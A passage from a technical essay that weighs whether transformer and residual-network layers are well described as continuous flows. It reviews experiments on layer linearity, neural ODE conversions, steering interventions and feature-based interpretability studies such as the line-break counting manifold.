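Kayal and Dashti's best error with a nonlinear method was 0.64, far worse than predicting no change. They take this failure as a reason to prefer the linear model, but an error that large means the nonlinear fit itself went wrong, so it is little evidence about whether the layers are linear.

The modes do carry information about the subject. For each subject, Kayal and Dashti took the space spanned by the 50 strongest modes. When they fitted two halves of each subject's questions separately, the two spaces matched for 97% of the subjects in Qwen2.5-3B, against 2% by chance. The nearest other subject belonged to the same broad field 72% of the time, against 24% by chance. They did not test whether averaging the representations for each subject would do as well, so the result doesn't show that the dynamics carry the information.

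If the interior layers were a single invertible matrix, they could not make any classes linearly separable that weren't already. A matrix applied to one token also cannot bring in context from other tokens. The small remainder that the matrix does not explain therefore matters more for separation than the 99% it explains.

### Drift, noise and what the noise contains

Predicting the step instead of the next representation removes the effect of copying. Quemy (2026), in *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, predicted the step in two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. For each vocabulary token, Quemy averaged the representations at all positions where that token comes next. The average for "dog" includes the representations at "the" in "he walked the dog" and at "her" in "she fed her dog". These averages are the class means of next-token prediction. Each token's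 averages form a path through the layers, and Pythia-160M yielded 25,268 paths.

Quemy builds on a model by Sarfati and colleagues, who described a prompt's path through the layers as a drift plus random noise. According to Quemy, their drift rotates and stretches the space linearly, and their noise is the same in every direction and at every point. Quemy fitted more flexible versions and tested them on tokens left out of the fit.

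With each representation reduced to 16 numbers, a quadratic drift predicted the step better than a linear one at every layer of both models. In Pythia-160M, the median share explained was 0.83 for the quadratic drift and 0.69 for the linear one. Most of this advantage was misleading, because 88% of it remained when Quemy replaced the real layers with maps that were exactly linear, apart from a shift, in all 768 dimensions. The points form a curved cloud, and reducing them to 16 numbers makes linear motion look nonlinear. In the full space, Quemy put the nonlinear share at 3% for the averaged paths and at a median of 17% for individual representations. Averaging over contexts removes much of the nonlinear part, which presumably contains the effect of context.

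Quemy then simulated whole paths by applying the fitted drift and fresh noise at each layer. In the middle of the network, the simulated tokens had only 0.53 times the spread of the real ones. When each simulated token instead kept the deviations of one real token throughout, the spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real spread at every layer but the last. Much of the apparent noise is therefore a lasting difference between tokens. Each path here stands for one next token, so a model that draws these differences at random loses information about the classes it should keep apart.

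Quemy's data also bear on the clustering theory. Rigollet points out that the attraction equation moves each token towards higher values of a smoothed density of the tokens. In Pythia-160M, the steps pointed towards higher density for 48% of the tokens, no more than chance. This does not refute the theory, because Quemy estimated the density across the vocabulary, while the theory concerns the density of tokens within one text. But trained layers evidently do more than move points towards regions that are already dense.

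### Running trained layers through a solver

If a pretrained model's blocks take small, smooth steps, a more accurate solver should be able to replace each block's single step without much harm. Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic System Inspired Continuous Large Language Model for AI4Science Tasks*, made this replacement in Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They treated each attention and feedforward block, with its pretrained weights, as a separate vector field and followed it for one unit of time using two steps of the midpoint method. Each midpoint step computes the velocity at the starting point, moves half a step, computes the velocity there, and uses that second velocity to take the full step from the starting point.

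The folding block x + 2 ReLU(−x) would not survive this unchanged, since two midpoint steps send −1 to −0.25 instead of 1.

Before retraining, Fan and colleagues multiplied the weights of one layer at a time by factors between 0.5 and 1.5. Prediction error was usually lowest near a factor of 1, so the original weights were a sensible starting point. This test compared converted models only with each other, and did not measure how far conversion moved the predictions from the original model's. They then retrained all the weights on about 20 billion tokens, enough that the blocks could have become smoother.

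After further fine-tuning on eight scientific tasks, the smaller converted model averaged 17.8% exact answers, compared with 10.1% for the ordinary Qwen3. A fairer comparison is with a control that trained on the same text and also evaluated each block four times, but by repeating it instead of using a solver. The control scored 12.0%, so the solver's way of combining evaluations evidently helped on these tasks. The experiment is weak evidence that the original blocks were smooth, and Fan and colleagues themselves call the result "piecewise continuous", since every block keeps a separate field.

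Jemley (2026), in *Continuous-Depth Transformers with Learned Control Dynamics*, trained a small model of about 30 million parameters with a neural ODE in place of its two middle layers. Switching from the four Euler steps used in training to an accurate adaptive solver changed the trajectory by only 0.068%, so the block passes a test like Ott and colleagues'. It passes partly because it moves the data so little, since a learned factor scales its velocity to 0.065 of the computed value. The velocity field also contains no attention, so each token moves through it independently, as in an ordinary neural ODE.

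### Interventions

Jemley's model has a control number as an input to its vector field. Jemley trained only the ODE block, using the sentence "The movie was". Setting the control to +1 then gave "good" a probability of 98%, and setting it to −1 gave "bad" a probability of 88%. With the control at 0, "good" already had a probability of 91%. The experiment covers one sentence and two words, and Jemley did not train an ordinary block with the same control for comparison. Activation steering, an established method that adds a fixed vector to a model's representations, does not need a vector field.

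Fernando and Guitchounts moved Llama's representation of one prompt to points on a two-dimensional grid and let the remaining layers run. When they did this at layers 7, 15 and 23, the paths tended to return towards the original one, but at the first and last layers they often ended far away. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the middle layers correct errors. But placing a representation on the grid discards everything outside two of its 4,096 dimensions, so a return within that plane does not show that the model recovered the information needed for its prediction.

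The clearest practical gain so far is a reduction in the computation needed for training. In *A multilevel approach to accelerate the training of Transformers*, Lauga, Chaumette and colleagues (2025) treated a 12-block transformer as a fine approximation of a flow, and its odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks as two coarser ones. Early in training they alternated between the full model and the two half-depth models, and reached the same loss with 44% less computation. If neighbouring blocks were snapshots of one smooth field, they could have copied each trained block's weights to its neighbour. They judged that this would lose too much information with only 12 blocks, so they moved each neighbour's weights only a quarter of the way towards the trained block's.

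## Whether the flow picture explains separation

Chris Olah, whose 2014 essay first drew layers as continuous motion, no longer relies on that approach. In a May 2025 discussion on the forum Hacker News of *Deep Learning Is Applied Topology* (2025), a blog post based on his essay, he wrote that he had tried hard to understand networks through topology and had found it useful in places. But after a decade of working on what goes on inside networks, he wrote, "I just haven't gotten that much traction out of it". He reported much more success with the ideas that concepts correspond to directions in a network's representation space, called features, and that features connect to form circuits, which carry out a computation step by step.

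Olah's comment is about topology, which ignores distance. Another participant in the discussion objected that nobody should ignore scale when telling a tabby cat from a tiger. A vector field includes distances and speeds, so Olah's verdict doesn't necessarily apply to flows. His comparison with features still applies, because a vector field doesn't come with names for the concepts a network uses either.

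### What features and circuits add

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and they wanted to know whether it had first identified the state as Texas.

They first trained a more readable replacement, with 30 million features, for the model's feedforward layers. They labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then traced which features influenced which others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The Dallas features also promoted "Austin" directly.

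To check this account, they intervened in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

A flow account of the same sentence could plot the last token's path to the region for "Austin". It could also describe the swap as a displacement partway along the path, after which the remaining layers carry the point to the region for "Sacramento". This agrees with the description in terms of features, but the researchers knew which displacement to make, and what it meant, only because they had found the features.

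Explaining a model through its features also has limits. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. Their replacement model reproduces the original model imperfectly, and the method takes the attention patterns as given without explaining them.

### Choosing the path between layers

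As with Olah's animations, a layer determines only where each point starts and ends. A flow can rotate the plane by a half-turn clockwise or anticlockwise, with any number of extra full turns, and so the reader may have made up the path in between.

Engineers have the same problem when they try to recover a continuous motion from occasional measurements. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *A Sampling Theorem for Exact Identification of Continuous-time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, use the example of a rotating rod. If the rod turns 240 degrees clockwise between photographs, the photographs fit a turn of 120 degrees anticlockwise equally well, and anyone who chose this slower motion because it looks simpler would be wrong.

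More frequent measurements solve the problem. Yue, Thunberg and Gonçalves (2016) show in *Inverse Problems for Matrix Exponential in System Identification* that, for a linear system, only one vector field fits the measurements if we know that nothing rotates by half a turn or more between them. Zeng and colleagues extend the result to a class of nonlinear systems.

These theorems give the flow view only limited support. They assume that a single unchanging field produced all the measurements, whereas each block of an ordinary residual network has its own weights. They also assume that something moved between measurements. The rod had a position between photographs, but a residual network computes nothing between blocks. *Differential Equations for Continuous-Time Deep Learning* (2024) also warns that residual networks are discrete, while neural ODEs are continuous. This objection doesn't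 apply to a neural ODE, because the field is part of the model.

For residual networks, the best reply is that small steps leave almost no choice about the paths points take through a layer. If f has a Lipschitz constant below 1, the block x + f(x) cannot merge two points, and neither can x + t f(x) for any fraction t of the step. The points can therefore move in straight lines without colliding, and these paths form a flow.

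A single half-turn fails this condition. Its added change is −2x, so every point is at the origin halfway along its straight path. But if ten layers each turn the plane clockwise by 18 degrees, each change has a Lipschitz constant of 2 sin 9°, or about 0.31, and the straight paths stay within about 1.2% of the clockwise circles. An anticlockwise reading is still possible, but it would need a 342-degree turn at each layer. So the objection applies mainly to networks that take a few large steps, and the tests of step size described earlier can show whether a network does.

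The timing remains a free choice. *Deep Neural Networks Motivated by Partial Differential Equations* (2018) calls the final time arbitrary, and *Continuous-in-Depth Neural Networks* (2020) treats the time scale as a setting that trades off against the total time. Doubling the time and halving every velocity gives the same map. A claim that points speed up in the later layers therefore assumes that every layer takes the same amount of time. Claims about the shape of a path or the order of events do not depend on this choice.

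### Flows for meaningless labels

If someone labels each training image by tossing a coin, the steering constructions described earlier still provide a flow that separates the two classes, because they work for any labels. On new images, this flow would do no better than chance. The existence of a flow that separates the training data therefore cannot explain why a network also classifies new data correctly.

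A defender of the flow view can answer that meaningful labels allow a gentler flow. Suppose every training point must finish at least 1 unit from the boundary, on its class's side. With random labels, two points only 0.01 apart may belong to different classes, and the flow must move them at least 2 units apart. By Grönwall's lemma, LT must be at least ln 200, or about 5.3, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the field and T is the total time. If points of different classes are always at least 0.5 apart, this lower bound falls to ln 4, or about 1.4.

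A gentle flow also limits where new points can finish. If a training point finishes 1 unit from the boundary, every point that starts within e^(−LT) of it finishes on the same side. This distance is 0.25 for LT = ln 4 and 0.005 for LT = ln 200.

This answer is correct but explains little. The guaranteed distance is at most half the distance to the nearest training point of another class. Within that distance, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point gives the same answer. Álvarez-López and colleagues' trained flow had less than half the error of this nearest-neighbour rule, so gentleness in this sense cannot account for how well the flow did. The argument also applies to any network with a known Lipschitz constant, whether or not it resembles a flow.

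Experiments can show whether a flow moves new points in the same way as training points. In the single-turn spirals of Pacifico and colleagues, the provisional label never changed for 37% of the training points and 36% of the test points, and the other labels settled at times with almost the same distribution in both sets. The learned motion therefore carried over to new points from the same spirals. The vector field alone cannot explain why training found a motion that carries over, because that depends on the training process and the data.

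### Fields nobody can look at

Olah's essay studies networks with only a few dimensions because they are much easier to explore. The pictures that made the flow view attractive all come from such networks. In the pixel space of Fashion-MNIST, a plot of two coordinates shows, on average, 2/784 of the squared length of a random movement, or about 0.26%. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 coordinates, it shows about 0.05%.

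Planar pictures also give a misleading idea of what makes separation difficult. The disc has to squeeze through a gap in the ring only because it cannot leave the plane. One extra dimension removes this obstacle, but someone who learned about separation from planar pictures would expect much of a network's computation to go toward overcoming it.

Studying a field without looking at all of it requires knowing what to calculate. In the planar disc-and-ring model of Pacifico and colleagues, the eigenvalues could not reveal the unplanned attractor, but the distance from the disc's points to their intended equilibrium showed that something was wrong. The median distance at the end of the flow was 1.03, compared with 0.15 in the model with a third coordinate. The same measurement would also detect such a failure in 784 dimensions, although it would not show where the points had gone.

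A projection is more trustworthy if changing the representation only along the projected directions changes the network's output as expected. A plot alone cannot show whether this happens.

### What the flow view can explain

The flow view's best results are about what networks of a given kind can and cannot do. A flow of the plane cannot separate a disc from a ring around it, and no flow can unlink two linked rings. These results explain limits without describing how a particular network works, much as conservation of energy explains why every perpetual-motion machine fails without describing how any particular engine works.

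Such a result can explain a particular failure if experiments rule out other causes. Pacifico and colleagues tested whether their planar model misclassified some points of the disc and the ring only because it was badly trained. They kept the model and training procedure but changed the labels so that one class lay on the left and the other on the right. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 99.98%. Adding a third coordinate had also removed nearly all the errors, so the failure came from the combination of nested classes and a two-dimensional space.

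The flow view has also led to useful predictions about architecture. Haber and Ruthotto used it to double a network's depth without losing accuracy. Scaling by 1/L, as an ODE limit requires, let Dey and colleagues reuse the same training settings at very different depths. These predictions concern how networks respond to design changes, and they can be right even if no one knows how a particular network separates its classes.

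The flow view lets researchers calculate and limit the rate of stretching, as De Marinis and colleagues did. This rate explains why a model is robust to small changes to an input, but it does not identify which features of the input the model used.

### One computation, described twice

In the 2025 discussion, Olah wrote that linear representations do not necessarily conflict with the manifold hypothesis, the idea that data lie near curved surfaces of low dimension. Five months later, he co-authored *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which used both features and geometry to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku places line breaks in fixed-width text.

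In one of their examples, lines hold up to 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to work out the lengths itself.

Ten features track the number of characters in the current line. Each is active over a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The researchers averaged the representations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. The ten features cover overlapping stretches of the curve.

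The curve matters because it lets the model compare two counts. A simplified version places both the character count c and the line width k on a circle, at 2 degrees per character. An attention head rotates the counts by 16 degrees and takes the inner product with the width, which gives

cos(2(k − c − 8)°).

This is largest when exactly eight characters remain, whatever the width. If both numbers lay on a straight line, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing with the count instead of peaking near the end of the line of text.

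A single head leaves some cases ambiguous. For example, one head in the real model gives similar outputs when 5 or 17 characters are left. After finding the first such head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there would be others. They then found several with different offsets, and the heads' combined output distinguishes these cases.

The last step makes the cases where the next word fits on the current line of text linearly separable from those where it doesn't. Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions. If we plot one against the other, the diagonal where they are equal separates the two cases. In the example, 8 characters remain and the word needs 10, so it doesn't fit. A flat boundary based on the averages also worked fairly well on real text. It ranked a place where the line should break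 above one where it should not 91% of the time.

Interventions supported the account. Replacing the count within the six-dimensional space changed whether the model broke the line. Removing this space from an early layer greatly increased the prediction error only where the next token was a line break. Inserting "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes, diverted the counting heads' attention and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs tested had a much smaller effect.

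In the study, a linear fit along one direction accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the count. A researcher who stopped there would have concluded that the model stores the count along a line, and would have missed the bending that makes the comparison possible.

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and interventions alone but made little progress, partly because they were looking for the wrong quantities. They learned what to look for from the features, then used geometry to replace many interactions between features with a few curves and rotations. This reduced what they call the "complexity tax" of a description in terms of features. The features still needed interpretation. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, which repeats the analysis on openly available models, recovers detailed information about position from features but finds that automatic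 labels often miss their role in counting.

So a geometric account and a feature account can describe the same computation. But this geometric account doesn't describe a flow, because the rotation happens inside an attention head's comparison of two tokens and doesn't carry a representation from one layer to the next. The researchers also didn't need to assume that the layers take small steps. The study therefore supports describing representations geometrically much more than it supports describing layers as vector fields over depth.

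### When a flow account would count as an explanation

A flow account of a particular network should make concrete claims that others can test. A forum post praises *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues' 2020 essay on circuits, for making such claims about networks.

A flow account of separation has to be simpler than the network and still predict what it does with new inputs, such as which ones it will misclassify, or how it will respond to a change. Starting the flow at a new input and reporting where it ends doesn't count as a prediction, because that only runs the model. The unplanned attractor in the disc and ring example meets this standard, because finding it allowed Pacifico and colleagues to predict a change that would break their model.

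The prediction should also concern something that recurs when the network is retrained. In all six runs from different starting weights, the planar model failed to bring the disc's points to their planted equilibrium. In the illustrated run of the version with a third coordinate, the disc passed beneath the ring. But the data are the same above and below the plane, so which class went underneath depended on the starting weights. An explanation should therefore include the passage through the third dimension but not which class goes underneath.

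Interventions should have the effects the account predicts, including no effect where it predicts none. If vertical movement separates the classes in the field that lifted the disc out of the plane, holding every point at height 0 should destroy the separation. Halving every vertical velocity should leave every label unchanged, because the boundary is at height 0. An intervention such as deleting a whole block is much weaker evidence, because it would damage the network whether or not the account is correct.

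Finally, the flow account should be simpler than a list of what each layer does. If every block needs its own unrelated field, the account has as many parts as the network has blocks, and calling them a flow adds nothing. One could test this on a network of 100 blocks by keeping the changes added by every tenth block and interpolating between them to replace the rest. If the network's predictions stay about the same, about ten fields are enough to describe all 100 blocks. Fan and colleagues' converted language models are no simpler in this sense because each block keeps a separate field, whereas the planar model of Pacifico and colleagues uses a single field for all 40 of its steps.
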